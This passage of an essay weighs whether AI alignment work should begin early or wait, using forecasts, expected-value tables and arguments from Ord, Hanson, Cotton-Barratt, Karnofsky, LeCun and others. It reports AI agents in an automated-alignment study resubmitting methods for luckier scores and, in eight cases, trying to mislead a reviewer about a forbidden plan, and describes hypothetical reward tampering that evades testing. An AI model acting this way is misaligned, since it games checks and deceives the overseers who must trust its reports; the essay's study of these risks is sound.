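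Few people still defend the first premise in its 2015 form. In late 2026, a reasonable person can still put the most likely date for the transition in the 2040s or later, but being confident that it won't come in the next ten or fifteen years is much harder to justify.

### Whether distant work should wait

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell replies to the second premise with his own comparison, in which astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in 50 years. Nobody would call it too soon to worry or wait until the 49th year to start building a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

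Russell's reply defeats the premise as a general rule, but the asteroid is a favourable case for him. Its date is known, the collision is certain and the physics is settled. Early effort against an asteroid also achieves more than late effort. If one ignores the details of its orbit, changing its speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 3,000 kilometres off course in ten years and twice as far in twenty. Ng thought early effort on AI achieves less than later effort, because nobody yet knows what to work on. He could therefore accept everything Russell says about asteroids and keep his view of AI, but his argument would then depend on his claim that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, and no longer on how far off human-level AI is.

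Russell suggested that a better comparison than overpopulation on Mars would be a plan to move the human race there with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat. Human-level AI is the stated goal of much AI research, while nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. It is therefore reasonable to ask those researchers what happens if they succeed, but this doesn't show that an answer given decades ahead would be useful.

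A better defence of the second premise is that people can start later, once the transition is closer. This works if they can recognise when to start and still have enough time left. So far, forecasts have been a poor guide to when to start. *Broad Timelines* reproduces a chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. If the original forecast had been right, AGI would still have been about 45 years away at the end of that period. Someone who had planned to start when AGI looked 20 years away would have had to do so during those five years.

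The remaining time could also shrink quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, would happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Although most of these forecasters thought such a speedup unlikely, someone who intends to begin work 15 years before the transition has to plan for the possibility of having only five.

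Ord adds that the uncertainty about dates will probably last until events are under way, when only the crudest responses remain. He compares officials who choose whichever plausible date they like to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. A 2015 reply in the forum thread about Ng made the same point on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. The commenter wrote that MIRI was not confident that human-level AI would come soon, but thought the uncertainty was a reason not to count on having enough time.

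### How much an early arrival counts

Researchers who gave late median dates for human-level AI have usually also put substantial probability on the early years, which a median doesn't show. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance by 2040, but their overall median date for a 10% chance was 2022, a decade after the survey. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the pooled answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. They also gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, although the 50% date was 2116.

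The formula for the probability shift turns this into a rough estimate, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose someone gives the transition a 10% chance of coming within 10 years, 40% between 10 and 30 years, and 50% later or never, and that relevance times additionality (r × a) is 0.25 in the first period, 0.02 in the second and 0.001 in the third. A sceptic accepts those r × a values but gives the three periods probabilities of 1%, 19% and 80%.

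| Period | r × a | Moderate's chance | Contribution | Sceptic's chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 0.25 | 10% | 0.0250 | 1% | 0.0025 |
| 10 to 30 years | 0.02 | 40% | 0.0080 | 19% | 0.0038 |
| Later or never | 0.001 | 50% | 0.0005 | 80% | 0.0008 |
| Total | | | 0.0335 | | 0.0071 |

The moderate thinks a transition in the first decade is unlikely, yet that decade supplies about 75% of her total. If she planned only for her median date, 30 years away, she would ignore most of the good her work might do. The sceptic gives an early transition a tenth of the probability she does, but his total is about a fifth of hers because over half of it comes from the middle period. If a career of relevant and additional work would cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected reduction is about one in 30,000 for the moderate and one in 140,000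 for the sceptic.

A fivefold discount could decide between two careers of otherwise similar value, but it is smaller than many of the other uncertainties in the estimate. Two people who agreed on every date could easily differ by more than a factor of five on how much a career in alignment research achieves when it does matter.

A person has to be about as confident as Ng sounded to get a much bigger discount from distance alone. If they give human-level AI a 0.1% chance of arriving in the first decade, 1% in the next two decades and 98.9% after that, the total falls to about 0.0014, less than a twentieth of the moderate's. But Ng also said he did not know when human-level AI would come, and someone who does not know cannot be 98.9% sure it will take more than 30 years. In 2015, being that sure would have required strong evidence against the many researchers who gave a 10% chance of its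 arriving in the following decade or so, and Ng's observation about translation was not strong enough.

Ord's 2026 forecast gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and even odds by 2038, which implies roughly 40% within ten years. For someone with those dates, the first decade alone would contribute about 0.1 at the same r × a of 0.25, three times the moderate's whole total. The 0.25 may now be too high, since many more people work on alignment than in 2015 and any one person's work is less likely to be additional.

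The moderate's total in the original example also depends heavily on that value. If r × a in the first decade were 0.02, the same as in the second period, her total would fall from 0.0335 to 0.0105 without any change in her dates. Instead of disputing the dates, a doubter would therefore do better to argue that today's work would miss its target even if the transition came within ten years. Ng's remark that human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms points toward this argument, but it is a claim about what later researchers will know, and it could be true however soon they learn it.

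## The argument that later researchers will know much more

Suppose the vision researcher of 2015 grants that the transition could come in ten years or in sixty. She can still say that people who work on alignment five years before the transition will be able to study the system that matters, or its close relatives, while she has to guess what it will look like. Her guess is probably wrong, so most of her work would probably not apply to the real system. She concludes that people who care about the outcome should save their effort until they can see what that system looks like.

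The argument implies a lower value for relevance in the formula. It also assumes that people can save effort for later, but while they can save money, researchers can't save their working hours.

### Two versions of the case for waiting

A participant in a 2025 online debate among effective altruists made an especially strong version of this argument. The participant argued that nobody yet has a correct theory of how minds work, and that the safety research effective altruists fund bears on at most one of at least five proposed routes to AGI. If scientists understood how to build AGI in five, ten or fifteen years, the participant argued, a $1 million grant might then produce more useful knowledge about alignment than Dustin Moskovitz's whole fortune would today. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplies much of the money that effective altruists give away.

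The participant's best evidence came from the history of symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules. Many AI researchers worked on these systems thirty years ago, and the participant argued that even a hundred or a thousand times as much funding for them would hardly have added to what people know about AGI today.

The figures in this argument don't support its conclusion. If the five routes are equally likely and present research helps with only one, waiting to learn the right route makes the work five times as valuable. But the argument compares a million dollars with a fortune of billions, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference, since researchers could not spend billions on alignment as productively as the first million. Explaining the rest requires near-certainty that present methods won't lead to human-level AI. The participant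 added that the real number of routes might be a hundred or a million, but being able to conceive of many theories doesn't make them equally likely, and large neural networks have produced far more results than the alternatives.

The economist Robin Hanson has made a more moderate case, which treats effort as an investment. If people will know much more later, and can trade resources today for more resources later, they should be strongly tempted to wait. Hanson thinks that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources spent, even if they are spent over only a few years, and that engineers can do plenty of useful work on concrete designs once they see what form the systems take. He makes an exception for "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that there are few visible signs of trouble beforehand, so people who expect it have to work far ahead. If people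 expect a clear warning instead, they can wait even if events then move quickly, as long as resources can move quickly too. Hanson would still have a few people keep watch and tell everyone else when to start.

He also distrusts people who call for more. Researchers in most fields say their own field deserves more money, so he thinks outsiders should demand better evidence than such claims. That demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to vision researchers who say talented people should stay in vision.

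One reply to Hanson is that researchers cannot make the trade he describes. A person who declines to work on alignment in 2015 does not create an extra alignment researcher in 2040. A funder can invest the money, but the savings will achieve little if the field later has plenty of money and too few qualified people. The vision researcher could not save her five years for later. She could keep her machine-learning skills up to date and switch to alignment later, but this would save effort for later only if she meant to switch.

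### Which kinds of work lose by starting early

Some people who want a lot of early work also accept that later research is better targeted. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short essay from July 2014, Toby Ord uses the term nearsightedness for the difficulty of making out a distant threat's form, its likelihood and the best way to deal with it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have exposed herself to bad luck by not waiting.

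Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This is an informed guess that covers several losses, including work that others would have done anyway and work that later tools would have made easier. The fraction would therefore be higher if it accounted only for lost relevance.

Ord also described kinds of work that benefit from an early start. Course-setting means working out which direction to take, for example whether a movement should train specialists in one risk or people with general skills. The sooner people correct a wrong direction, the less effort they waste. Self-improvement includes education, better organisation and political influence, provided that the gains last and take little effort to maintain. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money, raising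 funds or recruiting people who go on to recruit others. He thought an early hour of movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, but warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. Ord therefore recommended more course-setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, with most of the direct research afterwards. He supported some early research, mainly for its side effects. It could show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject and give a movement something concrete to organize around.

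Whether it is better to wait depends on the kind of work. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of direct research is well aimed 30 years before the transition and 50% is well aimed five years before it. An hour of direct research is then five times as likely to be well aimed if it is done at the later date. But if someone can spend the early hour on something that grows by 10% a year, it will have become about 10.8 hours (1.1^25) after 25 years.

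| Use of one hour, 30 years ahead | Hours of research it yields | Share well aimed | Well-aimed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at once | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Research 25 years later | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Earn money, invest it at 3% a year, pay for research 25 years later | 2.1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Start growth of 10% a year, do research 25 years later | 10.8 | 50% | 5.4 |

On these numbers, an hour spent starting growth is worth 54 times as much as an hour of immediate research. It is also worth about 11 times as much as simply waiting, so doing nothing until the transition is near is a poor choice too.

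The figure of 10.8 hours depends on generous assumptions. The early hour must initially bring in a full hour of extra labour, and that labour must grow by 10% a year for 25 years. The recruits must be people who would otherwise have done something else, and they must stay, work as well as the person who recruited them, and turn to research at the right time. If the growth stops after ten years, the early hour yields only 2.6 hours.

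A natural limit on the field's size would weaken the case for expanding it early even more. When a field grows at 10% a year, making it 1% bigger advances its growth by about five weeks. If it then levels off before the transition at a size it would have reached anyway, it gets there five weeks sooner but has no extra people at the transition. Ord expected movements to level off once they had reached the people most naturally interested. His figure of a hundred hours would take about 25 years of growth at 20% a year, or 48 years at 10%, and few movements sustain either rate that long.

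The argument from future knowledge is therefore strongest against technical research that depends on the design of a particular system. It is much weaker against training people, saving money or building an institution that can change its plans, because these remain useful even if researchers guess wrong about the system. Course-setting falls in between, since choosing a direction also takes foresight. The division is less clean than the table suggests because, as Ord recognised, a field that postponed all its research would have little to teach its recruits.

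### Effort when the date is uncertain

The table assumes that people will know when the transition is five years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015) drops that assumption in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He asks how to divide safety work between a world in which human-level AI comes "soon", within 20 years, and one in which it comes "later", in 20 to 70 years.

Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and reasonable guesses differ by several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt argues that the chance of solving such a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources people put into it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/R, where R is the total that people will have spent by the deadline. An extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to a problem that gets 100 researcher-years as to one that gets 1,000. If AI comes soon, there is less time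 for anyone to work on it, so R is small and each unit counts for more. His first model compares the value v of one extra unit of work on each problem:

v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [R(later) / R(soon)]

Here p is the probability of each case, and n is how well aimed present work is at that case. Ord gives nearsightedness as a reason to delay direct work, but in this model it is a reason to aim present work at early dates, because people can see those more clearly.

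Early work has an advantage because nobody in the 2050s can help with a transition in the 2030s. Solving the easiest problems first does not add to this advantage, since it leaves later researchers with harder ones and only the total progress matters.

The first model assumes that work today has no influence on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work on each problem grows exponentially, so raising the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The ratio then depends only on the two probabilities and the amount of work already done on each problem. He collected estimates from researchers at the institute.

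| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Aim of present work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work for the early case is about three times as valuable even though the early case is much less likely. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for the late case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to be somewhere between the two and concluded that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other.

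The estimates came from a handful of colleagues and varied widely. Multiplying all the lowest figures in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The form of the model is more useful than its output because it shows what a person has to believe to favor waiting. A low probability of an early transition isn't enough to justify waiting if hardly anyone is preparing for one.

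Cotton-Barratt suspected that people also avoid preparing for early AI for a less respectable reason, the fear of looking foolish. If someone rightly gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it, then in 99 cases out of 100 the work will look foolish afterwards, because observers will usually feel that the chance had been zero all along.

His "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AI is about as likely to arrive before then as after. Setting the first ratio to 1 and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the two results to 15 and 3. But the rest has changed too, because a large field now studies systems like the present ones, so early scenarios no longer suffer from the neglect that made work on them so valuable. If past and future work were each split equally between the two cases, the results would be 1.5 and 1.

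Ord's more recent advice is closer to Cotton-Barratt's than his 2014 essay was. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he recommends a mix of immediate work and slow projects that build on themselves. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the risk of publishing too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

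### Objections to waiting

Hanson's case depends on his view that total resources matter much more than time. But some research has to happen in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where the tenth storey cannot go up before the ninth. If a line of research has eight sequential steps and each takes two years, it takes 16 years no matter how many people work on it. Software managers have long known that adding programmers to a late project does little to speed it up.

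It is unclear how many years of alignment work must be done in sequence. Ord was less certain about this consideration than about any of his others, and noted that examples from business suggest a couple of years at most. Some people in the debate with Hanson thought that safe AI might require answers to philosophical problems that could take a century, but Hanson doubted that such answers would help engineers much. Open Philanthropy (2015) asked Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in AI at Stanford, whether any computer-security problems were unimportant in the near term but might need decades of research before advanced AI made them urgent. The need to work in sequence is a good reason to start several years ahead, but nobody has shown that it is a reason to start forty years ahead.

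Another objection is that some problems don't depend on how engineers build the system. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave examples in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015). One was wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal and neglects its task. Another was a system that, like a genie, grants a wish in a way the wisher would hate. Any machine that pursues goals could go wrong in these ways, so people could start thinking about them before knowing how the machine will be designed. Alexander also worried that machines might move from human level to far beyond it too quickly for research that waited for warning signs.

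Alexander's examples show that researchers can describe some problems decades ahead, but not that they can solve them. A precise statement of wireheading may stay correct for a century, but every proposed remedy depends on what kind of learning the machine does. The vision researcher could accept his examples and say that her five years would produce a better description of a problem for someone else to solve. That might be worth having, but it is a smaller benefit than the one her colleague offered.

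Late effort can also fail because researchers take years to train. A student who begins a five-year doctorate when the transition is five years away finishes as it arrives. Researchers and their teachers must be trained before the period when research can be aimed best. So even someone who strictly believes in waiting needs an earlier generation to do some of the work.

### A funder who changed his mind

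In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky announced that the Open Philanthropy Project would make AI risk a major priority in 2016. He had long thought the cause important and neglected, but his biggest reservation had been about its tractability. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical work would very probably be irrelevant. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

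He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He had come to believe there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the argument is much weaker if the methods have only 20 years to change. He had also talked to more people about open technical problems, and now thought there was substantial work worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive.

The problems he listed included getting a system to learn the values of other agents, making it robust when its inputs differ from those in training, and making its workings easier to understand. He explained one in detail. DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari games by rewarding it for a high score. A more capable system with access to the real world might find that it could maximize its reward by altering its own reward sensor and then preventing anyone from repairing it. The system might not discover this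 strategy until it was quite sophisticated, so it could pass every test and become dangerous only after release. If that is right, some of the warning that Hanson counts on will come late or not at all.

Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, he would still have made the cause a focus area, but a lower priority. For him, the open problems were enough to justify some funding, but most of the urgency came from the chance that transformative AI would arrive that soon.

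He also kept part of the argument he had rejected. Much of his near-term aim was to get more technically trained people thinking about the risks, which he expected to help even if the research he funded did not. Ord calls this growth, and a person could support it while expecting every early paper to be useless.

Karnofsky's evidence came largely from conversations. Open Philanthropy spoke to 25 of the 35 AI researchers it approached, and met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the 25 were broadly supportive but had not spent much time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky acknowledged that his closest advisers might be an echo chamber, and that it might be futile to plan for risks so distant and so poorly understood. A reader in 2016 who shared his old view had reason to take his change of mind seriously,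 but would have wanted to examine the technical problems for themselves.

### If AI systems do the safety research

Although forecasts of the time to human-level AI have shortened, the argument can still be made with AI systems as the later researchers. If AI systems will soon be able to do alignment research, a vast supply of cheap, well-informed labour may become available just before the transition, and a year of human work today may add very little to what that labour produces. Someone can believe this while expecting the transition within five years.

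In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal while neglecting what the user wants). Reward hacking is closely related to Alexander's wireheading, so at least that problem has persisted through a large change in how people build AI.

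For each failure, four copies of an AI agent first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix the failure in a small model with about two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their findings and a ranking of all the methods so far. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use data from the tests.

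The score for each test is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes, so a model that goes from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one further test hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

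On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI system questioned the models in open-ended conversations, the methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again while the researchers could not. The best automated result was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck inflates it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and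 scored above zero.

Another comparison is more damaging to the case for early technical work. Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the chips, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, someone who had saved a research budget until 2026 could have bought more than 35 times as many hours of this kind of work.

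However, the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. In 98% of their attempts on sycophancy they built on an approach that Wei and others had published in 2023, and in 95% of those on power-seeking they used preference optimisation, mostly another method from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the distance covered fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run is weak evidence. People had also created many of the tests, and without tests the agents would have had nothing to improve. But the human work the agents needed was only a few years old and concerned language models, so the study provides no evidence that research done decades ahead for an unknown kind of machine would help.

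A smaller experiment came closer to the situation that matters, in which one generation of AI helps to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the audit score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the results on the main study's hidden tests.

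The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The reviewer and the final check for cheating both used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that was would be more worrying.

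Chen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure. The tests are stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A new failure may have no test. The worst failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment would then advance more slowly than capability. Anthropic describes the results as "early positive signals" for automated alignment training.

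The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* sets out three conditions for fully delegating alignment research to AI systems. People must be able to judge whether the research is good. The systems must not be secretly working against the people they serve, since a hostile system could hold back its best ideas or plant errors in its results. And the systems need enough time and computing power to finish before more dangerous ones arrive. Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of meeting these conditions. He expects research quality to be hardest to judge in conceptual work, such as arguments about how a system will behave in circumstances nobody can safely test, because no experiment or agreed method settles who is right. Automated experiments might help indirectly, by giving people better ways to catch mistakes and detect hostile systems.

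Chen and colleagues use only problems with a score, so their study meets the first condition by design. They cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is most dangerous on problems without a score, where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. A saved budget would also be hardest to spend well on those problems, however cheap the labour.

Carlsmith's condition about time depends on how fast AI progresses once it can do research. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that self-improving AI probably won't cause an explosion in capability, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If so, people may have years to use automated researchers and check their work. If progress is much faster, they may have months, and the agents will have to rely on the tests, monitoring methods and trained reviewers that people have already prepared. A researcher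 who expects AI to do most of the alignment work therefore still has a reason to prepare these now, but far less reason to work on a training method that an agent could find within hours.

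## The argument that nothing useful can be done yet, or that it will not last

A researcher may think that anything people do now will be wasted, for reasons that don't depend on when the transition comes or how much more later researchers will know. She may believe that nobody can start on the problem yet, that engineers will solve it anyway, that the results won't last, or that they are as likely to do harm as good.

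Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, took such doubts seriously enough to list the claims that had to be true for his research to matter. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), a talk to students at Stanford, he gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cheap AGI would transform a world like this one | 95% |
| AGI is plausible within 50 years and will be the next big change | 60% |
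| People can do good by thinking ahead about AGI | 70% |
| The builders of AGI will use good alignment solutions if they have them | 70% |
| His own research is the right kind | 50% |

The product is about 14%, somewhat lower than his enthusiasm for the work would suggest. Halving each of the last three figures would bring it below 2%. Shlegeris called the claim about thinking ahead "kind of sketchy" and said people challenged it too rarely. He also said his 70% for it was really a weighting, because the question is how much less work achieves when it is done early.

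### No system to test

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the view that nobody can make AI safe before there is a system to test. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. He argues that engineers make complicated machines safe by testing and refining them, that they need at least a credible design before they can begin, and that nobody has such a design for superintelligent AI.

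LeCun usually compares human-level AI to the turbojet. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that worrying about human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a version set in 1920, in which he adds that AI will become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "iterative refinement". Gizmodo reports his view that restricting AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before they existed. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that when a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

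Yann LeCun gave the fullest version of this argument in a TIME interview while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and flown it across the ocean without testing it first. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he argued, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise and took decades. His comparison is a fair criticism of early work that only lists ways for AI to go wrong.

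In an editor's note to the interview, TIME pointed out that thousands of passengers died during aviation's trial and error. Each crash killed only the people on board or nearby, and everyone else could learn from it. Trial and error would work much worse for a technology whose first serious failure might be too large to recover from. LeCun answers that nobody would switch on an untested superintelligence. That is reassuring only if tests would reveal the fault, and Karnofsky's example of reward tampering gives reason to doubt that they would.

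The history of the turbojet also supports LeCun's argument less than he suggests. Frank Whittle filed a patent for one in January 1930 and ran his first engine in 1937, and the first jet airliner began carrying passengers in 1952. Someone facing LeCun's question in 1930 could therefore have had a design on paper and more than twenty years to think about it. Even earlier, in 1921, the engineer A. A. Griffith explained that solids break under far less force than the bonds between their atoms should withstand because tiny cracks concentrate the stress and then grow. Engineers later built on his theory to work out how large a crack an aircraft part can safely carry and how often to inspect it. But Griffith was not trying to make jet airliners safe, and fatigue cracks still destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954. His example supports early research on the general ways in which learning systems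 fail much more than it supports research on the safety of one imagined design.

Shlegeris suggested starting with easier versions of the problem, such as how to use an infinitely fast computer safely to do good. Such a computer could run any machine-learning program, so this should be no harder than using a real AI system safely to do good. Yet Shlegeris did not know how to use one to develop a drug for a particular disease. He concluded that researchers could work on this easier problem immediately, and that if they could not solve it, they were not ready for the real one.

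The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the easier version is the best place to start. Real systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, and researchers may find a way to control them that relies on this training. They would then have solved the real problem first, and the owner of the infinitely fast computer could copy their method.

Shlegeris relied more on a comparison with computer security. He imagined an operating system that controls nuclear weapons on a satellite for 40 years and can't be corrected after launch. Some early decisions about how to write software make it drastically easier or harder to prove secure, so the programmers need to know about them before they begin. But the programmers know what an operating system is. Shlegeris could name only one group that had usefully solved a technical problem twenty years ahead, the cryptographers who devised codes that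 quantum computers could not break, and he doubted that they did it to be useful. A student replied that those cryptographers at least had a fairly precise definition of a quantum computer, while nobody had one of AGI.

LeCun has done some of the work that a strict version of his argument would rule out. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make advanced AI safe, and he proposed building in fixed objectives so that a system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thought writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws. This might not work, because people find loopholes in laws and a capable AI could search for them much faster. Still, other researchers can examine the proposal now, even though nobody has built the system it is meant for.

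LeCun's premise mostly no longer holds for anyone who thinks language models, or systems descended from them, could lead to human-level AI. Researchers can make a model lie, train it to stop, and check the result, as Chen and colleagues did with ten kinds of misbehaviour. LeCun can keep the premise because he thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that such models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. He favours an architecture called JEPA, which learns an abstract representation of its surroundings and makes predictions within it. Alliancy reports that he presented JEPA in Paris in September 2026 as a more complete route to AI that understands the world.

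If LeCun is right, much of what researchers have learned about language models may be of little use for the systems that matter, though some of it would still apply. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun attributed the July attack on Hugging Face to poor human oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the enclosed environments used for testing. A secure sandbox would help to contain an agent of any architecture, so LeCun's own explanation implies that people can do useful safety work before anyone finds the right design.

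### Ordinary development will solve it

Shlegeris thought that most problems get solved without special effort, so anyone who wants special effort on AI safety has to say why AI is different. He gave the example of a spaceship to Mars. Most possible designs would starve the crew, but nobody needs to campaign for enough food on board, because the builders do not want the crew to die and will notice the problem.

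In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that AI would turn out safe. They were Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University; Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI; Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, both doctoral students at Berkeley; and Robin Hanson. All five seemed to expect AI to advance without a sudden jump. Bergal, who led the interviews with Robert Long, noticed that much of their optimism rested on judgements about how researchers behave and how technologies usually develop, rather than on technical knowledge of the safety problem. Economists or sociologists might be better placed to assess those judgements.

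People often call this outlook "safe by default", but the phrase can mean either that no serious problem will arise or that one will arise and other people will fix it. Davis came closest to denying that there is a serious problem. In a 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, he suggested choosing a group of admirable people, now dead, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A capable AI could learn a lot about what they thought, but his instruction assumes that it will act on that knowledge.

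Hanson also doubted the problem itself. Economists study what happens when someone hires an agent who knows more than they do and may not share their interests. Hanson said the employer's losses in such cases tend to have a limit, even when the agent is smarter. Shah, who summarised the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, found this hard to believe of perfectly rational agents. He and others had looked for papers supporting Hanson's claim and found few.

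Shah and Gleave based their arguments more on the expectation that other people would fix the problem. Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90%, even if longtermists did nothing more about it. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers to learn from those failures because nobody wants to build a dangerous AI. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if AI progress jumped suddenly, though with much less confidence. Since he put the overall risk at about 10%, his estimates imply that the chance of such a jump was at most about one in seven.

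Gleave thought most AI researchers cared whether their systems caused harm but found it premature to work on the problem, because hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on it closer to the time. He put the chance that alignment was as hard as MIRI feared at only about 10%. He still saw value in laying the foundations of the field, and he asked what would help the people who would later face the problem.

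Christiano combined the two kinds of optimism. He thought that there might be no problem, that a little effort might solve it, or that people might agree not to build dangerous systems, and that any one of these would avert disaster. He estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He started from the view that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, because otherwise there would be hardly any left. A reader of the newsletter objected that this shows where most of the value lies, not how likely disaster is. If someone falls from a 90-storey building, nearly all the remaining value lies in the cases where there happens to be a net below, but the person will almost certainly die.

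The two meanings of "safe by default" affect different parts of the formula. If no serious problem arises, there is no disaster to prevent, so e is zero, though this is a doubt about the danger itself. If others will fix the problem, additionality is low. The same 90% chance of safety can therefore imply very different values of a(t), as these invented figures illustrate.

| | No serious problem | Others fix it in time | Disaster | Share of serious problems others leave unfixed |
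|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly relies on others | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 6 |
| Mostly doubts the problem | 85% | 5% | 10% | 2 in 3 |

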